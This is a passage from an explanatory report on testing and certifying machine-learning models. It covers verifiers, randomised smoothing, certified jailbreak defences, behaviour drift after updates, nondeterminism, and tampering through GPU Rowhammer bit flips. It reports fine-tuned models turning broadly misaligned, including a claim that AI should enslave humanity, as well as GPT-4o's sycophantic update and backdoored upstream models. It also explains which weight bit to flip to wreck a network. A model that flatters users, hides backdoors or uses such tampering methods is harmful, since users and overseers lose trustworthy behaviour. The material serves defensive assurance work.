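| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.12 to 0.22 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.32 |

The two rows cover every allowed input, and $y$ is positive throughout both, so they form a robustness certificate for the input 0.5 with a budget of 0.1.

If the weight 2 is changed to 3, the output at $x = 0.6$ is 0.6 − 0.8 − 0.28 = −0.48, so the proof no longer holds for the altered model. The new network rejects every input in the range. A smaller change, from 2 to 2.1, leaves $y$ positive throughout, but the old proof doesn't establish that, because its ranges for the second term used the old weight. One could prove in advance that the result holds for every weight below 2.2. Some tools, including the latest version of NNV from Vanderbilt University, can do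 this analysis on real networks.

Engineers can also train a network so that its intervals stay narrow. They train on the loss in the interval's worst case, which is never below the true inner maximum, whereas the attack used in adversarial training can underestimate it. If the worst-case loss is acceptable, the loss must be acceptable for every real perturbation. However, training also has to account for combinations that can't occur, such as an $x$ that is 0.4 and 0.6 at once.

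In theory, intervals are more powerful than the example suggests. Neural networks can approximate any continuous function, and according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), researchers have extended this theorem to networks whose properties can be verified with intervals. But the network constructed in the proof is probably exponentially large, so the proof doesn't help anyone build one.

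### Complete verifiers

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. The best known is α,β-CROWN, which a team led from the University of Illinois develops. It starts with straight-line bounds, which keep track of $x$ where intervals forget it. On the range from 0.4 to 0.6, the second term of the small network never rises above the line $x - 0.4$, which touches it at both ends. Substituting the line gives

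$$y \ \ge\ x - (x - 0.4) - 0.28 \ =\ 0.12 .$$

The two $x$'s cancel, and the bound proves $y$ positive without splitting. The bound is also exact, because $y$ is 0.12 at both ends.

To bound $y$ from above, the verifier needs a line that stays below the second term. Any line $\alpha(2x-1)$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 works. With $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$, the verifier can prove only that $y$ is at most 0.32, while $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 0.22, the true maximum. A large network has many such slopes, the α in the verifier's name, and the verifier adjusts them by following gradients, as in training.

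If the bounds are still too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the problem. It picks a relu whose input could be positive or negative, handles the two cases separately, and uses the β part of the method to include each case's sign constraint in the bounds. Thirty undecided relus could produce $2^{30}$ cases, about a billion, though good bounds usually settle whole groups of cases at once. The verifier checks many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

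An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tests what such tools can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

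| Network | Parameters | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks on CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network on Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The verifier settled every problem for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 62% for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 problems let the attacker change only one pixel, and the time limit for VGG-16 averaged 20 minutes, compared with 100 seconds for the transformers. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The transformer and CIFAR-100 percentages don't measure how often the verifier would succeed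 on ordinary photographs, because the people who set those problems had removed the ones a simple method could already prove.

One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. However, a program that always output "proved" would have received the same score, because the organisers of the problem set had removed most cases with known adversarial examples and no tool found a counterexample in those that remained.

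Verifiers work much better on networks trained for verification. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six such networks and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard version had an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% and a proved robust accuracy of 66.04%. At 8/255, the figures were 57.19% and 35.49%. The leading model on RobustBench has an ordinary accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, but that robust accuracy only means that known attacks failed. A company that insists on a proof would have to give up a lot of ordinary accuracy.

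Even for these networks, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, and it spent about 35 days of computing on those images alone. Because of such timeouts, the results don't show whether the standard or the wider version of the network at 2/255 is more robust. The wider version had a lower proved accuracy, 60.28%, but the verifier timed out on 14.33% of its images. Its true robust accuracy is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6%, while the standard version's is between 66.0% and 72.6%.

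### Networks that limit their own sensitivity

Instead of analysing a finished network, one can build it so that its output can't change quickly. A function's Lipschitz constant $K$ is the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. If a two-label network has score $f(x)$, then no perturbation smaller than

$$R = \frac{|f(x)|}{K}$$

in $\ell_2$ size can change its decision. For the linear classifier, $K$ is the $\ell_2$ size of the weights, 3.16, and a score of 2 gives a radius of 0.63. That is exactly the smallest successful attack.

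*LiST* (2026) notes that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard for deep networks, so researchers usually multiply the layers' constants together. With the ten doubling layers mentioned earlier, a score of 2 certifies a radius of only 0.002. Designers therefore try to give every layer a constant of 1 by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The product of the constants is then also 1, which is often close to the network's true constant.

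Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Lipschitz Thinking* that computing the certificate takes no more computation than a single run of the network. On the vial line, the computer could work out a radius for every photograph as it arrived, whereas a complete verifier might need minutes for each.

LipNeXt is the largest recent attempt, with up to two billion parameters. Convolutions, the sliding filters in most image networks, are hard to keep orthogonal. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution on an image that wraps around at its edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the whole image, possibly reversing the sign of every pixel value. They replaced convolutions with plain shifts and used orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. They also learned these matrices with a method that needs less computation than the usual one, which made the large networks practical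 to train.

On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter version had an ordinary accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255, about 0.14. Another version, trained for a budget of 1, had an ordinary accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that budget, a large improvement on the 14.2% certified by the earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison. The gain at the smaller budget is modest, because an earlier network with 86 million parameters and extra generated training images had already reached 40.7%. Both versions are also far less accurate than the best ordinary model in Bunzel's list, which has an accuracy of 91.00%. Networks with billions of parameters can now get this type of certificate, but their accuracy is still too low for most uses.

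### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier because it needs only the outputs. The computer makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. The certificate applies to this vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that the vote resists $\ell_2$ perturbations up to a radius that one can calculate, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) recounts. With two labels the radius is

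$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

The formula is easiest to understand if the boundary between accept and reject is flat and lies at distance $d$ from the input. A noisy copy crosses the boundary only if the noise in that direction exceeds $d$. If 10% of the copies cross, $d$ is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, and moving the input that far towards the boundary makes the vote a tie. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, shows that a flat boundary is the worst case, because the majority shrinks no faster with any other shape.

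With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is about 0.32. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all the values, each can move by about 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a fifth of a grey level. If the attacker changes only one value, it can move by 82 levels. On the vial line, turning ten pixels from black to white has an $\ell_2$ size of 3.2, ten times the certified radius.

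The company could add more noise to certify a larger radius. More noise raises the radius for a given $p$ but tends to lower $p$, because cracks become harder to recognise. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise already typically shifts each pixel by 64 grey levels, which could hide a hairline crack. Engineers usually train the classifier on these noisy photographs because it has to recognise cracks in them.

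The computer can only estimate $p$. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the label accept, the company can be 95% confident only that $p$ is at least about 0.88, and the certified radius falls to 0.30. The number of copies also limits the radius. When all 1,000 copies agree, the largest radius the company can certify with 99.9% confidence is about 0.62. With 100,000 copies it is 0.95, so a hundred times the computation increases the radius by about half. At that confidence, each certificate has up to a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, so ten of 10,000 photographs could have false certificates. Lipschitz bounds and complete verifiers don't have this kind of error.

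### Certificates for language models

Noise suits images better than text because, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks* points out, language models work with a fixed vocabulary, and there is no natural way to add a little Gaussian noise to a word. A defense can instead delete words at random from many copies of a request and follow the majority result. Suppose each copy keeps every word with a probability of 10%, and the model refuses 95% of the copies. If an attacker replaces five words, 59% of the copies will contain none of them, so the attack affects at most 41%. The model still refuses at least 54% of the copies, which is a majority. With six replaced words, a majority is no longer guaranteed.

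But a model may not be able to judge a request from a tenth of its words. The guarantee also covers only replaced words, and someone trying to jailbreak a model (to get a response its developer trained it to withhold) can rephrase the whole request. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general and a method that needs no access to the weights, so it works on closed models. Any such guarantee still depends on which edits the analysis allows.

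The Lipschitz approach is hard to apply to attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different words. Hu and colleagues left attention out of their network because, they say, it has no straightforward Lipschitz control.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to bound attention directly. They work on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and believe that nobody had verified a model of this size from input to output before. They perturb embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens (words or pieces of words) inside the model. The largest perturbation they allow is between 3% and 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. No other text lies within the certified region, so the certificate doesn't rule out any attack that someone could type.

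The bounds for the whole model also rest partly on sampling. Zhang and colleagues estimate one error term from samples and double it for safety. They have a formula that would give a strict but looser bound. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, which is good evidence but weaker than a proof. On the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, they certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks and random sampling failed to break 90.9%. Each case took about 45 minutes.

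### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers a set of changes around a particular input. Turning a vial by two degrees, for example, falls outside the set. Researchers can sometimes define a more useful set. Some VNN-COMP problems cover small movements of a camera. Others cover a box around several paraphrases of a sentence in a small classifier's input space, though a new paraphrase can still fall outside the box.

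A certified accuracy of 41% describes the test images and doesn't carry over to any particular new photograph. If the vial line computes a radius for each photograph as it arrives, the company learns that a small perturbation didn't cause the decision, but the decision may still be wrong. For example, a model that accepts every vial has an unlimited radius on every photograph, including photographs of vials it should reject.

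Rounding can also undermine a proof. Most verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. Ladner and colleagues had to settle on one software version and one type of processor to judge counterexamples near the boundary, and they admit that the answer depends on the implementation. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Rounding also affects Lipschitz networks. If it leaves each of 32 layers with a constant of 1.001 instead of 1, the network's true constant could be 1.03, and the certified radii would be about 3% too large.

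The verifier may also have bugs. At VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN had one, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and NeuralSAT had 94. Agate had 955, at least partly because of a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples, which is less serious than a false proof. SobolBox sometimes reports a property as proved from samples, and its developer describes these results as unsound. "Verified" in a supplier's document could therefore mean several things, and the company should ask which tool and method produced the result. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

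Finally, a certificate covers only the network, not the system around it. Suppose the line's software sharpens each photograph before passing it to the model, and this triples small differences in brightness. A certificate for changes of three grey levels at the network's input then covers changes of only one level at the camera. Also, if the line accepts a vial only when the probability of "accept" exceeds 90%, a proof that "accept" always scores higher than "reject" doesn't show that the vial will pass. None of these methods detects whether a technician has loaded the wrong weights file.

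## Why does test evidence depend on the model staying the same?

Attack tests and certificates both describe one served configuration. For the vial company, that was version 3.2 of the model, with a particular camera, image filter, acceptance threshold and computer. If any of these changes, the evidence still applies only if somebody has shown that the change doesn't affect the results. This is true even of small changes to the model's parameters, because the size of a parameter change has no simple relation to its effect on the model's behaviour.

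### Small changes with large effects

Suppose the linear classifier with 1,000 weights of +0.1 or −0.1 takes input values that lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, and that it gives one input a score of +2. If every weight moves by 0.005, a twentieth of its size, in whichever direction lowers this score, the score falls by 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.005 = 2.5 to −0.5, and the decision changes from accept to reject. Doubling every weight and the constant changes each weight by twenty times as much but alters no decisions, because every score keeps its sign.

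Changing a model's weights affects its output through the same arithmetic as an adversarial change to its input. Although an engineer updating a model isn't looking for the most harmful change, training adjusts the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects don't necessarily cancel out as those of random changes would.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews direct evidence that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can change behavior unrelated to those examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, for instance that AI should enslave humanity. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. The effects can be small, though. Dickson fine-tuned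 nine open models on insecure code and found a misalignment rate of 0.68%, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning.

This doesn't mean that a changed model is probably worse. Many changes are harmless, such as moving the weights file to another folder, and engineers make most updates because they expect an improvement. But they can't tell from the size of a change whether it is harmless.

Some evidence also survives a change of model. The leak test catches 95% of cracked vials whichever model runs the camera. Evidence about how the company develops its models, such as a record that two inspectors checked every label, can survive too. It supports the claim that the company tends to make good models, but it is much weaker support for the claim that version 3.3 resists a particular pattern on the glass, since a careful process can still produce a bad version.

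### How to show that a change doesn't matter

Suppose the company replaces its image filter and wants to go on using its accuracy figure of 99.6%. It can run the old and new configurations on the same $n$ photographs and count how many go from right to wrong ($b$) and from wrong to right ($c$). The estimated change in accuracy and its approximate standard error are

$$\hat d = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

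With 2,000 photographs, $b = 7$ and $c = 3$, accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.51 points to a gain of 0.11. If the company decided beforehand that it could tolerate a loss of one point, it has shown that the change is small enough. Finding no disagreements in only 100 photographs would still be compatible with a loss of up to three points, even though it sounds more reassuring.

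The comparison covers only what the company measured. All seven new errors might be cracked vials that the line now accepts. Robust accuracy might also have changed, and the company would need a separate comparison under attack to check that.

An unchanged language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Kaplan cites a study in which unchanged versions disagreed with themselves on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. Without such a baseline, a 5% disagreement between an old and a new version is hard to interpret. Kaplan therefore begins with a null test, which compares two samples from one unchanged model and should find no difference. He also fine-tunes models on mixtures of good and subtly harmful medical advice to learn how large a shift must be for his questions to detect it. When he finds no change, he reports how large a change he could have missed.

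In Kaplan's trial on two small open models, harmful advice made self-interested behaviour and compliance with harmful requests more common, while correct advice had a far smaller effect. A single score averaged over all the questions would have missed the shift. Kaplan says the method reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points. That is enough to rule out a broad change in behaviour, but not an increase in a dangerous failure from one answer in 1,000 to five in 1,000.

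### What else has to stay the same

The weights file is only one part of the served configuration. The table lists other parts that can change while the file stays the same, with invented examples.

| Part | Example of a change | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | The server rounds the weights as it loads them | Scores near a threshold cross it |
| Preprocessing | A new camera driver sharpens each photograph | Faint patterns become stronger |
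| System instructions | The operator tells a chatbot to keep answers short | Answers leave out a warning |
| Decoding and reasoning settings | The software picks words more randomly, or cuts reasoning short | Answers vary more, or hard problems go wrong |
| Conversation history | The software drops old messages to save money | The chatbot repeats itself |
| Retrieval sources | Someone replaces the manual that the chatbot searches | Correct answers become wrong, or the reverse |
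| Tools | A search tool returns five results instead of ten | The chatbot misses the relevant page |
| Filters | A new rule blocks some requests | Fewer harmful answers, but more refusals of harmless requests |
| Serving software and hardware | Some requests go to another type of server | Some users get worse answers than others |

A system instruction can have a surprisingly large effect. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the instructions for Claude Code, its programming assistant, that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for two models.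 Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning in March, and later in March it introduced a bug that made the assistant lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. None of this affected the model's weights, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), so a customer who checked a hash of the weights would have found nothing wrong.

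Turning reasoning on or off can also change a safety test's result. One of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights behaved steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An operator who switches reasoning off to save money therefore can't rely on a safety test run with it on. The finding comes from one small model that Kaplan altered on purpose, so the effect may be weaker or absent elsewhere, but testing both settings isn't hard.

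Compression may reduce robustness more than ordinary accuracy. Operators often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, which shifts the scores slightly. Suppose compression moves the vial model's scores by up to 0.1, and 1% of ordinary photographs score within 0.1 of the threshold. Ordinary accuracy can then fall by at most one percentage point. But an attack pushes scores towards the threshold. If 15% of attacked photographs are still classified correctly but score within 0.1 of the threshold, robust accuracy could fall by up to 15 percentage points, or more if the attacker adapts to the compressed model. These numbers are invented, and a real model might lose no accuracy, but the company would have to repeat the attack tests to find out.

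### When users met changed behaviour

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of such changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. In one task, the models were told to reason step by step and decide whether a number is prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had largely stopped writing out the steps, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four.

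An earlier version of the study tested only prime numbers, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected to this test in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". A test with only prime numbers would therefore show a collapse in accuracy even if neither version could tell primes from composites.

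The later figures partly resolve this objection. They come from 500 primes and 500 composites, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The June version scored close to that because it called nearly 99% of the numbers composite. But the March version scored 84.0%, so it wasn't always giving one answer. Without the instruction to reason step by step, the March version scored 59.6%.

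Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that a model's behaviour can change without any loss of capability, and that a slightly different prompt may bring the old performance back. That may well be true of GPT-4, but it does little to help a business whose software sends the same prompt every day and so depends on the model's behaviour. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had got weaker, but still asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changes without documentation (Willison, 2023).

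A model can also change while researchers are studying it. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measures how often language models try to persuade people on harmful topics. Google changed the Gemini models available to the researchers twice while they were designing the test. On two of the most extreme topics, the latest version of Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions. The model had become safer, but the earlier results no longer applied to it.

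*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of ChatGPT-5 from October 2025 with results that another project, SpiralBench, had published in August. In August, negative behaviours outnumbered positive ones about ten to one, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. Differences between the two teams' methods could explain some of this, but their results for an older model, GPT-4o, were about the same, which makes a real change in ChatGPT-5 more likely.

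OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model was too eager to please, and would validate users' doubts, fuel their anger or urge them to act impulsively. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. So a company can't safely assume that changes it approved one at a time will be safe in combination.

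OpenAI had also tested the combined model. The results looked good in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company had expected a subtle update and didn't announce it in advance. By then it had released five major updates under the name GPT-4o in about a year.

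Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025 arose in the systems that serve its models. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. Even at a steady 1% of requests, someone who sent 36 independent requests would have had a 30% chance of being affected. (In fact the faults clustered, because a user sent to the wrong server was likely to stay there.)

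The second fault made some servers give a high probability to words that didn't belong, so an English answer might contain Thai characters. The third emerged from a repair. The software had been mixing 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and different parts of it could rank different words as most probable. Engineers fixed this and removed an earlier workaround, which had been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates their code for the chips. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could depend on whether debugging tools were on.

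Anthropic's regular evaluations didn't detect the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The risk also depended on which service a customer used. The routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. Testing a model on one service is therefore imperfect evidence of how the model with the same name behaves on another. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these accounts themselves, and outsiders can't check most of the details. However, both companies admit to failures in their own testing, which they had little reason to invent.

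### Why the same weights can give different outputs

A language model produces text one token at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

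An unchanged model often gives different answers to the same request. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each token depends on the ones before it, so a small difference like this can lead to quite different text later on.

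The cause is rounding. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 would give 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 would do the same. But adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,238 rounds to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result slightly. When two tokens have almost the same probability, that small difference can decide which one ranks first.

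Thinking Machines Lab argues that when language models generate text, the order of the sums varies because of how servers batch requests. A server handles several users' requests together, and the software may split up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. One person's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. People often attribute the variation to parallel processor cores finishing at unpredictable times, but the Lab argues that a server would do the same sums in the same order if it received exactly the same set of requests again.

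After the lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the researchers hadn't tried hard to make the new code fast. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, builds on this work.

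The model in the Feynman experiment was static, since its parameters stayed fixed, but it was not deterministic, since identical requests got different answers. A vial model that learned every night might be deterministic all day, but it would not be static because its parameters would change overnight. Being static or deterministic does not make a model robust.

Test evidence can still be useful without determinism, but it describes how often each kind of output occurs. If the "New York City" answers had been dangerous, a tester would have had a 99.2% chance of missing the problem after asking once and a 45% chance after asking 100 times. The measured rate applies to later use only if everything that affects it stays the same, which for a hosted model can include server load. Determinism helps most after an accident, because investigators can run the same input again and see what the system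 did.

### AI impermanence and certification

Certificates usually last for a fixed period, often on condition that the system doesn't change much. In *AI Impermanence*, Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) question whether this can work for AI. They call the tendency of AI systems to change "impermanence". Change can happen by accident (a camera wears out, or the outside world changes), through occasional updates, or by design, in systems that keep learning. They interviewed 26 experts about how impermanence affects certification and other assessments.

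The researchers draw eight implications. Assessors struggle to tell wanted changes from unwanted ones, to test for outside events that haven't happened yet, and to work out what retraining has altered. Rare cases and human biases may become apparent only after certification, and the certificate may not hold when a company deploys the system in a new region. Its validity depends on the inputs as well as the system. A system that learns in use needs repeated reassessment, which may cost more than the system is worth.

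Test evidence can go out of date even if the model never changes, because performance also depends on the inputs. Brecker and colleagues give the example of Instacart, a grocery delivery company whose model suggested replacements for out-of-stock products. In March 2020, when the pandemic suddenly changed how people shopped, the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%. A certificate that remained valid as long as nobody altered the model would have given customers false confidence. The researchers advise assessors to set a separate validity period for each system, according to how fast its inputs and surroundings change. Kapusta and colleagues similarly want any declaration of assurance for defence systems to depend on continued upkeep, with new validation at intervals or after particular events.

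An organisation can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how it manages its AI work. Because the certificate covers the management system, it can remain valid through many versions of a model, but a customer who wants to know whether version 3.3 works still needs a test of that version.

The interviews are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but they can't show how often certified systems fail. They also date from 2022, before most of the hosted language models discussed here existed, and only four of the 26 experts were assessors.

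Brecker and colleagues object to treating static systems as safer than learning ones, since a static model can go out of date. They also argue that learning should usually make assessment results more reliable, because learning systems aim to improve. But aiming to improve doesn't guarantee improvement, and OpenAI also meant its withdrawn update as an improvement. A static model does have a practical advantage for an assessor, because if its accuracy falls, learning can't be the cause, and the company can start by checking the lamp, the camera and the rest of the configuration.

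## How can a deployed model be altered, and how is that detected?

A model can be changed at each place it passes through between training and use. The vial company might take an image model that another firm trained, train it further, and store the result in a registry, a catalogue of approved versions. The inspection computer then copies the files to its disk, loads the weights into memory and applies its own settings. If a company rents a model over a network, most of this happens on someone else's computers.

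The table gives an invented example for each place and shows whether the hash of the weights file would still match the one the company recorded on approval.

| What changes | Example | Hash of the weights file |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream model | The image model already had a backdoor when the company got it | Matches |
| Whole file | Someone puts version 3.1 in place of 3.2 | Doesn't match |
| Some weights | An intruder edits one layer | Doesn't match |
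| Configuration | A technician lowers the acceptance threshold | Matches |
| Memory | Bits flip after the weights have loaded | Matches |
| Hosted service | The provider quietly runs a cheaper model | The customer can't compute it |

*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) lists tampering with a stored model as an attack and tells organisations to ask how they protect a deployed model from modification. It also assumes that an attacker needs physical access to a device to exploit its hardware, but attackers can now cause memory faults without that access.

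### Bit flips in GPU memory

A graphics processor (GPU) keeps a model's weights in memory, where each bit is a small electric charge. Accessing one row of memory very frequently can drain charge from nearby rows and flip bits there, an effect known as Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first successful Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU, as some cloud services allow. The attacker needs no administrator rights and doesn't touch the victim's files.

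The researchers switched off the card's error correction and tested four of its memory banks (it has at least 192) for 30 hours each. They found eight bits they could flip. They found none when they ran the same tests on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, and on a laptop's RTX 3080, and they couldn't establish why.

Eight bits out of roughly 400 billion sounds harmless, but the effect depends on which bit flips. The networks in the experiment stored each weight in 16 bits, usually as

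$$w = \pm\,2^{\,e-15}\left(1+\frac{m}{1024}\right),$$

where five bits encode $e$ and ten encode $m$. The top bit of $e$ is worth 16, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. A weight of 0.1 becomes about 6,550. In the linear classifier with 1,000 weights of ±0.1, that one weight would count for far more than the other 999 put together.

Lin and colleagues attacked five networks that sort photographs into 1,000 labels. They made up to 50 attempts on each network, which took about half an hour, and each attempt hit a different, randomly chosen weight. These are the worst results for one of the eight bits:

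| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one bit flip |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

Random guessing would score 0.10%. These results are the worst of 50 attempts, so they don't show what an average fault would do, but the networks lost an average of 20% of their original accuracy after only two attempts and more than 99% after eight. A second bit did similar damage. Two others, both in $m$, could change a weight by a few per cent at most and lowered accuracy by no more than 0.08 percentage points. The attack also did little to networks with 32-bit weights because none of the flips hit the critical bit, though the researchers expect a longer search to find one that does.

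A model that has lost all its accuracy is easy to notice, but a backdoor planted by a bit flip would be harder to find. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research that demonstrated such an attack.

Their main remedy is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%. NVIDIA also advised customers to turn ECC on, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*.

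A year later, that advice was no longer enough for some cards. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported up to 23,500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block. ECC can't correct two, and with three it may change the block to a wrong value without reporting an error. On an A6000 with ECC on, there were 94 errors that the memory detected but couldn't correct and one that it missed. Each detected error crashed the GPU, which happened about once an hour.

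For the vial company, a crash is better than a wrong answer, so ECC is still worth using. But the researchers also used these errors to gain administrator control of the host computer. An intruder with that control could change the weights, the settings and the program meant to check them. The attack didn't work on any of the newer GDDR6 cards the team tried, or on GPUs with GDDR6X or high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type in the A100. NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. The researchers recommend stronger error correction and memory that counts how often each row is accessed. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, though the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

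### Hashes and signed manifests

Changes to files are much easier to detect, because the inspection computer can compare each file's hash with the one recorded at approval. With SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, changing one bit of a file changes about half of the hash's 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

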